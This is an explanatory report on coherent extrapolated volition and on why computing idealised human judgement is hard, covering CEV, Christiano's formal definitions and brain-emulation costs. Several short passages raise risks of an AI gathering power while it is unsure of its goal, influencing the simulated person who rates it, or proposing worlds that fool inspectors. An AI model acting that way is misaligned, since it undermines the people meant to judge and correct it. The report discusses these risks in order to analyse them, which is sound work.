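# Coherent extrapolated volition and the difficulty of computing idealised human judgement

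## Knowing what people want and knowing what they would conclude

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal of a very advanced artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a system should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. He wrote the paper for the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. CEV is an example of indirect normativity, in which designers specify a procedure for finding the right values instead of trying to list the values themselves.

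CEV depends on a hypothetical process of learning, arguing and reflecting, which this section calls idealised deliberation. Humanity won't actually carry out this process, so a system that pursued CEV would have to work out what people would conclude if they did. The system might know everything that people want today and still be unable to work this out.

### Two boxes and a diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows all this and gives Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't get him the diamond he wants.

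The case is easy because Fred's aim never changes and he lacks only one fact, which the helper knows. Someone who thinks that AI should simply satisfy people's preferences can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the case, because Fred preferred the diamond all along and box A was only a mistaken means of getting it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the usual form of this view, in which a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system aligned with many people does the same for their preferences taken together. Fred's case doesn't distinguish this view from CEV.

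Yudkowsky's next example does separate the two. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Before he could answer, he would need years of teaching and would have to consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He might become someone the present Fred would not recognise. Yudkowsky adds that Fred's life could go in several ways from here, and that the different Freds would probably write different AIs. Fred's present wants already supply part of the answer, since he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is. But most of the rest of his answer would not appear in any list of what he wants now.

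### The clauses of the definition

The diamond illustrates the first condition in Yudkowsky's definition, that people *knew more*. The next, that they *thought faster*, covers cases where people already have the facts they need. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. Given another week to think, but no new facts, they would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster, and "thought longer" would mean much the same, since what matters is how much thinking comes before the answer.

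Another condition is that people *were more the people we wished we were*. In this version, Fred intends to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that belief would deepen as he grew older until he looked back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This condition is more contestable than the ones about knowledge and thought, because it lets one part of Fred overrule another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work, concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control the others.

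People also change their minds around other people, so Yudkowsky includes the condition that they *had grown up farther together*. The extrapolation has to include conversation, example and whatever social forces make people kinder, rather than have each person decide everything alone. He grants that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, but thinks it is no more so than a single mind.

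Yudkowsky uses *coherent*, the word that causes the most confusion, to limit what the system does. In a remark quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the system should act only on the parts of people's volitions that cohere and keep options open elsewhere. He is not predicting that everyone's volitions will agree, though the word can sound that way. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however far one extrapolates them, would want not to become paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The system would therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Coherence also depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not just how many people share them. In the 2004 essay, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. If nothing coheres, humanity does not want anything in the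 relevant sense, which Yudkowsky accepts as a possible result.

Finally, the definition applies to itself, because people's volitions are to count as people would wish them to count. The system therefore has to work out which of his desires Fred would want included in his volition before it can work out what that volition favours.

Arbital argues for aiming at what people would conclude rather than what they currently want. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values directly, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and there is no reason to think that people today have finished correcting their values. An indirect target is also easier to agree on. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let a machine weigh the evidence by common rules, even though each expects a different result. This works only if the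 machine can compute the answer, which is easy to take for granted when the question is about electrons.

Yudkowsky now treats CEV as a goal for a later system that its builders understand well, not for the first superhuman one. In 2004 he described what he would want the first superhuman system to do if his own project built it. Arbital instead suggests CEV for a project's second AI, after one that performs only limited tasks. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that what a CEV system would have to learn is "far out of reach for our first try". In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call CEV a question for a time when builders can aim an AI at a chosen goal, and mostly a distraction until then.

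### Learning, defining, computing

Even such a system could fail to find out what CEV requires, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

A machine might not know what people want. Fred might ask for box A because he wants a diamond and wrongly guesses that it is there, or because he is fond of box A. His behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, and there is a large literature on how a machine could learn preferences despite this ambiguity.

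A system might also know what people want but lack a usable definition of the idealisation. "If he knew more" is clear enough when someone is choosing between two boxes, but much less clear when applied to a whole mind. A page on the discussion site LessWrong, which treats extrapolated volition as a theory of ethics, points out that the things that would change a person's mind might include rotating patterns of pixels that hack the brain. The definition has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely alter beliefs, by standards the person would endorse. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed one formal definition.

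A system that has both the preferences and the definition must still compute the outcome. Yudkowsky wants to approximate the result of putting new knowledge into a person's mind, having that person sit and think for a year, and seeing what opinions would emerge after fifty years of growing up. He says the aim is to pose the question so that approximating the answer becomes a matter of simple fact. But answering a factual question can still take a prohibitive amount of computation.

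From here on, this report assumes that the learning problem is solved and that the system has a complete and correct account of what every living person prefers and how strongly. The idealisation must be defined exactly before it can be computed, and computing it is the difficulty that remains.

### A year of thought

One might expect little to remain. If a system really knows all of someone's values, surely it can read off what she would decide?

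Ruth sits on the board that manages her valley's groundwater. The board can let farmers pump freely, which will keep every farm going for two generations and leave almost nothing afterwards, or it can ration the water, which will cause some farms to fail now. Ruth knows her own values perfectly. She cares about fairness and her neighbours' livelihoods, hates to make anyone worse off, and can say exactly how she would trade these concerns against each other in any case she has thought about. The geology is not in doubt either, but she still does not know how to vote.

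Ruth has never asked herself whether fairness applies between people whose lives do not overlap, and nothing on her list of values settles it. In the third month a friend argues that rationing will change which farms survive, and so who marries whom and who is born. If pumping stays free and the valley dries out, the people who one day live there will be different people from those who would have lived there under rationing. Free pumping therefore makes none of them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Ruth finds the argument clever, but it bothers her. By the end of the year she has decided that her objection was to there being a valley full of thirsty people, whoever they are, rather than to particular people ending up worse off than they might have been, and she votes to ration.

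At some point in that year, Ruth went from applying her values to changing one of them. A perfect record of her preferences in January would have shown her objection to making people worse off, but not the concern she held by December, which decided her vote. She started deliberating from those January preferences. LessWrong's account of extrapolated volition likewise starts from everything a person currently values and then considers arguments that might change those values.

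One reply is that a truly complete record also covers Ruth's dispositions to revise her preferences, including which arguments move her, how far, and in what order, so the January record already determines her December vote, setting aside chance events during the year. This seems right. Yudkowsky allows for a complete readout of a person's brain as the starting data, which may leave nothing further to learn about Ruth. But the record determines her vote only in the way that the definition of pi determines its digits. Someone still has to compute the vote from the record, and the obvious method is to work through the year.

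### Uncertainty that only thinking removes

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also use pi in *Logical Induction* (2016) to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. They imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the input depended on a coin toss we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and we have to look at the coin because thinking cannot tell us how it landed. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, our uncertainty is logical, because the computation is fully specified but nobody has run it. We can resolve this kind of uncertainty by thinking alone. Soares and Benja Fallenstein remark, in the abstract that appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

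Arbital notes that under CEV, "What is right?" becomes a mixed logical and empirical question. How long the valley's water will last is an empirical question, which a geologist can investigate by drilling. What Ruth would conclude after a year, given everything about her and everything she would hear, is a logical question. Full knowledge of people's preferences would remove much of the system's empirical uncertainty but none of its logical uncertainty.

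Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. A Bayesian, in the words of *Embedded Agency* (2019), "knows the consequences of all of its beliefs," because if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, it follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a perfect Bayesian, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, suppose Ruth's full record and an exact definition of the deliberation together imply that she would vote to ration. A perfect Bayesian that was certain of both would, unlike any real system, be certain of the vote at once, with no year of thought and no calculation.

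The missing calculation matters more the larger it is. A laptop can find the 87,653rd digit of pi in moments. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A finite computation would find that digit, but by any known method it is far beyond any machine that anyone could build. Such a problem is intractable, meaning that it is computable in principle but needs more time or memory than any realistic system has. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) is about assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations that take too many resources to run.

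LessWrong's account puts moral questions in the same position. For a given person at a given moment, "right" refers to a fixed logical constant, the result of running the extrapolation on that person. We cannot run it, so we remain uncertain what is right. This account assumes that the extrapolation has a single result. Yudkowsky did not assume this in 2004, when he used "spread" to mean how unpredictable, intractable or random an extrapolation is.

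Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also calls encoding all human values intractable, but for a different reason. He proves a lower bound on the communication that many parties need to reach approximate agreement on many objectives, and this bound holds however much computing power they have. The difficulty of computing the deliberation would arise even if Ruth were the only person involved.

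If nobody can run the deliberation, a system will have to rely on a model of it, so the model's output needs its own name. A *verdict* is what idealised deliberation would conclude on a given question, such as Ruth's vote to ration after her year of thought. A *report* is what an imperfect model gives as the verdict. If a program trained on Ruth's letters runs for a second and prints "pump freely", that report is false, because the verdict is still to ration.

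Yudkowsky had something like this distinction in mind when he wrote that an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. The range describes the verdict, and the 99% describes how reliable the approximation is, if its error estimates are accurate. LessWrong's page makes the bolder claim that if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something true about whether eating cows is right. That claim depends almost entirely on the AI being trustworthy. A report is evidence about a verdict only to the extent that a different verdict would have tended to produce a different report, and calling a process an extrapolation does not ensure this. Yudkowsky gives the example of a process that replaces Fred with a potted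 plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, which would produce the same report whatever Fred would have concluded.

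## Writing idealised judgement as an exact computation

Nobody can compute a verdict until someone has specified exactly which computation would produce it. Christiano (2012) specified one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the post, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that they at least had something concrete to object to.

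His idea is to model a person, place the modelled person in hypothetical surroundings with enormous resources, and adopt whatever values they eventually decide on. Suppose the person is Ruth, from the groundwater board.

### The person and the computer

Christiano starts with a mathematical description of Ruth's brain, called H. The designers scan her brain and record how she responds to what she sees and hears. They define H as the simplest model that fits the data, which is roughly the shortest program that does so. Given what is on a screen, H outputs what Ruth would type. The designers don't need to understand how her brain works, because the definition only describes a search through possible programs, which nobody has to carry out.

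The search could find the wrong program. Christiano (2011) had pointed out a few months earlier, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. A program that simulates the whole universe would fit every recording of Ruth. But it would contain Ruth in her valley, and there is no obvious way to extract her and put her in front of a different screen.

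In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange, Christiano says that other methods have mostly superseded this part of the proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "the crypt". He thinks the other part, which he calls explicit extrapolation, is probably more important. It means finding out what someone values by asking what she would do in a favourable environment.

That environment is a computer, T, with no limits on speed or memory. T has no intelligence. The definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would be enough to define T, and so would a specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. Ruth types in a program and reads the result, however long the program would take on a real machine. She begins alone, but Christiano expects that she would soon make herself an extremely pleasant place to work and create a community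 to work alongside her, from emulations of herself or of others, or from people in simulated worlds like Earth.

Even in this sparse set-up, Ruth could accidentally start a program that never finishes. She would then wait forever, and the deliberation would have no output. T could cut off any program that runs for more than a million years, but Christiano wants Ruth eventually to be able to run programs for any length of time, and no general method can distinguish a program that runs for a very long time from one that never stops. One commenter suggested stipulating that T can determine whether a given program will ever stop. A definition can include such an instruction even if no real computer could carry it out, but this would make T somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

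### A function, a rating or a number

When Ruth finishes, she has to submit something the AI can use, and what she submits determines how much work the AI has left.

Ruth might write down a utility function, f, that scores every possible world. The AI then has to reason about only one deliberation, the one that ends in f. Once it knows f, it predicts the worlds its possible actions would lead to and applies f to each. Writing f is very hard for Ruth, because she has to put everything she has come to care about into a formula that also covers worlds she never thought of.

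Alternatively, she could rate worlds one at a time. Christiano uses this version in *Indirect decision theory*. With Ruth in his place, the utility of a world w is

U(w) = how good Ruth would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)], where do(a) means that the AI does a. Ruth no longer needs a formula, but w is now an input to her deliberation, which may go differently for each world. An AI that compares ten actions, each with a thousand possible outcomes, has up to ten thousand deliberations to reason about instead of one. The more widely it searches, the more likely it is to find a world that Ruth would misjudge. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay inspired by Christiano's proposal, describes terrible worlds that satisfy the criteria we would use to check them and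 would fool anyone who inspected them.

In the 2012 definition, Ruth outputs a single number, and U is that number. This confused some readers because U then has no input, and it isn't obvious how an AI could raise the value of a mathematical constant. But Ruth has an unlimited computer and can use it to simulate a copy of the AI, so her output depends on what the AI does. She can watch what the copy does about the valley's water, then type 0.9 if she approves and 0.2 if she doesn't. The AI therefore looks for the action a that maximises E[U | do(a)].

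With a single number, the designers don't have to decide what counts as a possible world, because Ruth can decide that for them. She can even use the number to get the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent. But the AI's task is harder than in the other versions, because it has to work out how Ruth, with unlimited resources, would respond to a simulation of the AI's own behaviour. An AI that can do this might also try to influence her response.

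Christiano later considered having Ruth rate actions:

U′(a) = how good Ruth would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

His reason was that do(a) hides a philosophical problem. To use U(w), someone has to say what it means to suppose that the AI does a, and how likely each world then is. If Ruth rates actions directly, she can settle those questions during her reflection. She then has to understand what the actions would lead to, but Christiano thinks this isn't much of a burden, because she only has to be as wise as the AI. A consequence that the AI can't anticipate won't change the rating it expects her to give. He doesn't claim that the change saves the AI any work, since it has to reason about what its actions would bring about whichever definition is used.

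### What precision buys

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define, although nobody could count the primes one by one. Similarly, once the designers have fixed H, T and the form of the output, U has a definite value even if nobody ever learns it, provided that Ruth eventually submits something.

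The comparison makes U seem more tractable than it is, though. No theorem gives even a rough estimate of what Ruth would conclude, whereas mathematicians can estimate the number of primes very well without counting them. By the prime number theorem, there are about x/ln x primes below x, and for an x this large the error is roughly one part in 10³⁰.

Christiano argues that an AI could still form well-founded beliefs about U without running the deliberation. We can already tell that Ruth would condemn torture, so an AI that can reason as well as we can will also expect this, and will avoid torturing people. A commenter challenged this step with a case in which the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of Ruth's brain scans, a string that anyone can calculate from the scans but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition of H now starts with a brute-force search for the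 scans that match the string. U has the same value as before, and we still know that Ruth would condemn torture, because we know what people are like. But an AI that has only the definition can't work this out, because it can't break the hash. Two definitions can therefore specify the same U but differ completely in how much an AI can learn from them.

The reply was that the AI could look beyond the definition, notice that humans are good at predicting one another, and then borrow their methods or ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI could do this without already having a usable model of a human. That doubt is weaker now that AI systems learn about people from vast amounts of human writing. A system trained this way doesn't need to reconstruct Ruth from her scans to guess that she hates torture. But torture is an easy case, because Ruth could have said in January that it is wrong, whereas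 she could not have said how she would vote in December.

### What the definition takes for granted

U is worth maximising only if H behaves as Ruth would and T doesn't distort her thinking.

One worry about H is that minds are fragile, so a slightly faulty simulation of a brain would be useless. Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon fails to predict the recordings and can be ruled out. That seems right for errors that show up in the recordings, but they cover Ruth's ordinary life, and H has to stand in for her through what may be centuries of thought in surroundings she has never known. A model could match every recorded hour and still go wrong forty years into the simulation.

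The worries about T are stranger. One commenter imagined kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years they might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that Ruth could make her surroundings as pleasant as she liked. He then raised the problem that someone who found herself with an infinitely powerful computer would realise she was in a hypothetical, and this might change her views about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

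Other commenters thought Ruth might simulate an attractive companion and never get back to work. Some thought organising a society of emulated people while keeping her own values from drifting was far too hard for one person. If she and her companions decided selfishness was right, they might tell the AI to serve them and not the people outside. She might also want to simulate Earth to see what the AI does, but a faithful simulation would include everyone on Earth who is suffering, and one commenter thought no moral person would run it. It's hard to say how seriously to take these possibilities, because nobody can build T and watch what someone does with it.

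### Value judgements in the set-up

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a more general objection, that every simplification in the model of the brain is a decision about ethics. For example, its author is less charitable when hungry, which seems a good reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people sympathise with the hungry. Perhaps the model should feel hunger but never decide anything while hungry. Each option produces a different model of Ruth, and over hundreds of years of thought a small difference between the models could lead to a different verdict about the valley.

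*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* finds the same difficulty in choosing the person, and prefers CEV partly because CEV consults more than one. It also objects that the designers must choose how long the deliberation lasts. This replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the less familiar question of how long to run a simulation.

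One can reply that the designers' choices are only starting points, which Ruth can revise. Someone in the 2012 discussion asked what would happen to U once people had modified themselves into something very different, and was told that H could simulate such minds on T. Similarly, if Ruth comes to think that she would judge better if she felt hunger, or after another ten thousand years, she can build that version of herself and submit whatever it concludes.

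The reply works quite well for the length of the run, because the designers can let Ruth decide when she is done. It works less well for the model of her brain, because Ruth can correct a bad choice only if the Ruth who results from it can see that it was bad. If leaving hunger out of the model has dulled her sympathy for hungry people, she may review the decision and find nothing wrong with it.

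The essay's author accepts that her moral views might still stabilise in the long run. Perhaps every reasonable starting point would eventually lead to the same, correct values, in which case the designers' choices would do no harm. But nobody can run the computations needed to check this, and the author wouldn't bet the future on it.

### The 2021 definition

Christiano changed the definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. He wrote it with Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One reason for the change, similar to the objection about the hash, was that an AI might be able to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract utility. Such an AI would be dangerous because, without knowing what its goal favours, it would have reason to gather resources in the meantime. Commenters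 in 2012 had worried that the AI might never get past that stage. Christiano's lesser concern was that the people in the 2012 definition live in conditions so unlike ours that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

Most of the report concerns how to get an AI to answer unambiguous questions truthfully when people cannot check the answers. The new definition of utility supposes that someone has solved this problem. Ruth still can't ask the AI which water policy is best for the next thousand years, since the answer may depend on concepts she doesn't have. But she can ask what will have happened to her by tomorrow. Each future that the AI considers contains people to whom she could hand over the decision, usually herself a day later. In the report's example, someone compares themselves tomorrow if the AI locks the door with themselves tomorrow if it doesn't. One of the two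 has missed a meal, so they choose the other. That person, H₁, chooses H₂ in the same way, and so on:

Ruth → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

The AI then takes the action it predicts H_limit would like most. Ruth makes only the first choice herself. The AI has to predict the others, because the people who would make them are in the future. Delegates late in the chain have learned enough to judge things Ruth can't yet understand.

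Christiano and his co-authors argue that a long chain of predicted people is easier to evaluate than H and T, because the AI needn't predict in detail what distant people would think. It only has to realise that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. So it keeps people safe, gains influence on their behalf, and waits for them to work out what they want. An AI that sought power for itself would also have to predict how its actions affect its influence far into the future, so they hope that an equally capable AI working for Ruth could make the same predictions. It also helps that the delegates are fairly ordinary people. Christiano would like them to be indistinguishable from people who will really exist, so that none has reason to think she is in a hypothetical.

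The new definition is less exact than the old one, and its inventors say they did not intend it to be fully precise. Because the future is uncertain, Ruth is choosing a probability distribution over delegates, and the inventors leave open how to combine those delegates' preferences. The AI must also work out how people would answer questions in futures that never happen. The inventors think this could remain an open problem even for an AI that truthfully answers every question it is meant to.

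The chain might also lead somewhere bad. Small errors at each step could add up, though the report points out that people already run this risk whenever they trust their future selves. Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows Ruth a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making them. She may see nothing wrong with how she reached that decision. Nearly all the versions of her who saw other advertisements think a world of paperclips would be bad, and the report proposes comparing her with them and giving more weight to what most of them think.

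The report then gives a case in which this rule fails. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition and slowly go mad in any other. They would go mad in most of the atmospheres the AI considers, so the rule would count madness as the right outcome. The AI needs a reason to favour conditions like those people have always lived in, so the designers again have to decide which deliberations count.

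A delegate may also have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a later Ruth realises that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If she says so, the AI will choose a different future, in which she won't exist. Christiano admits it isn't clear how to handle this.

The new definition comes closest to removing the difficulty for questions that can wait. If the AI can keep people safe and they are content for it to wait, they can deliberate themselves and tell the AI their conclusion. A comment in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a later discussion, describes the aim as having AI give people the time and safety to figure out what they want, while keeping options open. But the groundwater board has to vote this year. If people deliberate for generations, their conclusion will come too late to affect whether the farmers pump the water. The report's policy for the meantime is that AI should do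 the basics according to people's current moral views, but Ruth's views in January left her unable to decide.

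## What it would cost to simulate the deliberation

Ruth can't deliberate for centuries before the groundwater board votes, but a fast enough computer might simulate that deliberation in time. It would run a model of her brain, give it the books she would read and the arguments her friends would make, and see how the model votes. Whether this is feasible depends first on how much computation a brain does.

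### Operations per second

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation, and a machine's FLOP/s is the number it performs per second. Brains don't do arithmetic like this, so every estimate has to convert brain activity into an equivalent number of operations. The most common method counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with perhaps 10⁴ connections each. If every neuron fires once a second, and a computer needs one operation to reproduce the effect of one signal at one synapse, simulating the brain takes 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

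Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared counts of this kind with estimates made by other methods, such as working out the computation needed to replace the retina and scaling it up to the whole brain. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed, though he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶.

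### A thousand years of thought

Yudkowsky's sketch has someone think for a year and then grow up for fifty, but the hardest moral questions might take much longer. Suppose they take 1,000 years, which is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cost is

one person: 10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

eight billion people: 3.2 × 10²⁵ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁵ operations

The first number is surprisingly small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, one of the largest published estimates for a training run. Simulating Ruth's thousand years would take about a sixteenth as many. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith puts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, could run that simulation in two and a half years, and could simulate a single year of her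 thought in less than a day.

Simulating humanity's thousand years of deliberation would take as much computation as 500 million training runs the size of Grok 4's. The Fugaku supercomputer would need 20 billion years to do it, longer than the age of the universe. Companies may have trained larger systems since Grok 4, but a run a thousand times larger would still use only 1/500,000 of the computation needed.

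A computer that can perform enough operations might still be too slow. Ruth's thoughts in March depend on her thoughts in February, so the computer has to simulate them in order. To fit a thousand years into the year before the vote, it must run her at a thousand times normal speed. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, calculate that the processors running one brain at normal speed must be within 300 kilometres of each other for signals travelling at the speed of light to arrive in time. At a thousand times normal speed, the limit is 300 metres.

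Memory is a constraint too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* allows 10¹⁵ bytes for a brain, so eight billion brains would need 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. Carlsmith's figures assume that a machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) identifies memory capacity and data transfer speed, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

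### How much of Ruth to copy

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is an estimate of the computing power needed to do the tasks that a generic human brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour. Using it here is a problem because a machine could match Ruth at every such task and still vote differently from her.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. The totals below are based on their rates over the same thousand years.

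| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |
| Electrical currents within neurons | 10²² | 3 × 10³² | 2.5 × 10⁴² |
| Chemical concentrations within neurons | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10³⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁵³ | 2.5 × 10⁶³ |

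The row requiring the least compute is probably too coarse. John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop behind the estimates, thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would require at least the second row, and probably the fourth or something finer. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants also chose a level between the second and fourth rows. Carlsmith suspects that strong selection effects shaped who attended, and he considers the numbers very rough. The second row's figure also doesn't match its own inputs, which multiply to 10¹⁹. But if the participants were right, simulating Ruth alone would take from 60 times to 600 million times as much compute as Grok 4's training run.

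Better estimates will have to wait for better neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith noted in 2020 that no simulated worm yet behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues have since cited models that reproduce particular behaviours.

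Simulating a long deliberation also requires modelling slow changes in the brain that a shorter simulation could omit. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model that only had to be faithful for a few days could probably ignore the growth of new neurons. But over months the branches of a neuron grow and retract, and they think this remodelling is likely to matter for learning. A simulated Ruth who couldn't learn couldn't show us what Ruth would think after learning more. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these slow changes to add little computation, but someone has to understand them well enough to write the program.

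### More than one run

The calculation so far covers one run of the deliberation. If the system follows the definition in which Ruth rates possible worlds, it may need ten thousand ratings to compare ten actions. Simulating all of humanity from the beginning for each rating would take 2.5 × 10³⁹ operations in total, even at the lowest rate.

Much of that work would be repetition, because most of what people learn in a thousand years has nothing to do with any particular plan. The system could simulate the thousand years once, save the result, and then, for each outcome, give the people in a fresh copy one more year to think about it. This would reduce the simulated history from ten million years to 11,000, a factor of about 900. It wouldn't work for a plan that made people doubt something they had settled in the first century of the simulation.

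If people deliberated alone, the system could also save compute by simulating only a random sample of them. If 80% of humanity would end up agreeing with some proposition, a sample of about 2,700 people would estimate that share to within two percentage points 99 times out of 100. Simulating them would take about as much compute as 170 training runs the size of Grok 4's, compared with 500 million for all of humanity.

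CEV rules this out, because its definition has people grow up together. Each person in the sample needs friends and opponents, who need friends and opponents of their own. Passing a sentence from one simulated person to another takes very little computation compared with simulating their thinking. The simulation needs so much computation because it has to include so many people, and because we don't know who should talk to whom. They can't all meet, even in a thousand years, since one person would need about 15,000 years to spend a minute with each of the others. If the order of the conversations affects the result, the system has to try many orders to find out how much.

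### Why more computing power won't give an exact answer

With a bigger computer, the system could run a more detailed model more times, but it still couldn't determine exactly what the real Ruth would conclude.

One reason is chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. If they differ by δ₀ at first, then after a time t they differ by roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

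where λ is a positive number that sets how fast they separate. A prediction that can tolerate an error of Δ therefore lasts for a time of about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). The logarithm makes extra accuracy a poor bargain. If errors in a model of Ruth grew tenfold every day, measuring her brain to one more decimal place would extend the prediction by one day, and extending it by a year would take 365 more decimal places.

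Nobody knows how fast errors grow in a brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They don't think this rules out brain emulation, because brains already work despite a lot of noise. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, it will behave as the original might have behaved. Ruth's model therefore follows one of the ways her year could have gone. If she would condemn torture in all of them, the model will show that, but her vote on the water may depend on which one it follows.

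Chaos causes less trouble if the designers define the verdict as the output of a particular program, as Christiano did. The verdict is then whatever the modelled Ruth concludes, even if the real Ruth would have decided otherwise. A program that starts from the same numbers always gives the same result, even if its behaviour is chaotic, so someone with enough computing power could run it and get the exact verdict. Chaos would only hinder those who tried to approximate the verdict.

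Quantum physics makes the real Ruth even harder to simulate. Yudkowsky says that no amount of computing power would let anyone simulate people perfectly, because chance events at the quantum scale would make the simulation and the person diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some processes in brain cells involve so few molecules that a random encounter between them can affect whether a gene switches on. This doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, and they find no evidence that it is one. Yudkowsky makes an exception for people who already live as software on hardware shielded from the outside world. Even then, he thinks nobody could extrapolate humanity perfectly without running the process.

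Other people also introduce accidents. Ruth changed her mind after a friend made a particular argument in the third month, but the friend might have caught a cold that week and never made it. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could predict real-world social interaction, but he expects a population to be easier to predict than any one member. This holds if people make up their minds independently. If eight billion people each have an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree will almost certainly be within 0.002 percentage points of 80%. But people who talk to each other don't decide independently. One persuasive speaker can move millions the same way, and the average may then be no easier to predict than that speaker.

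### When the simulation is a person

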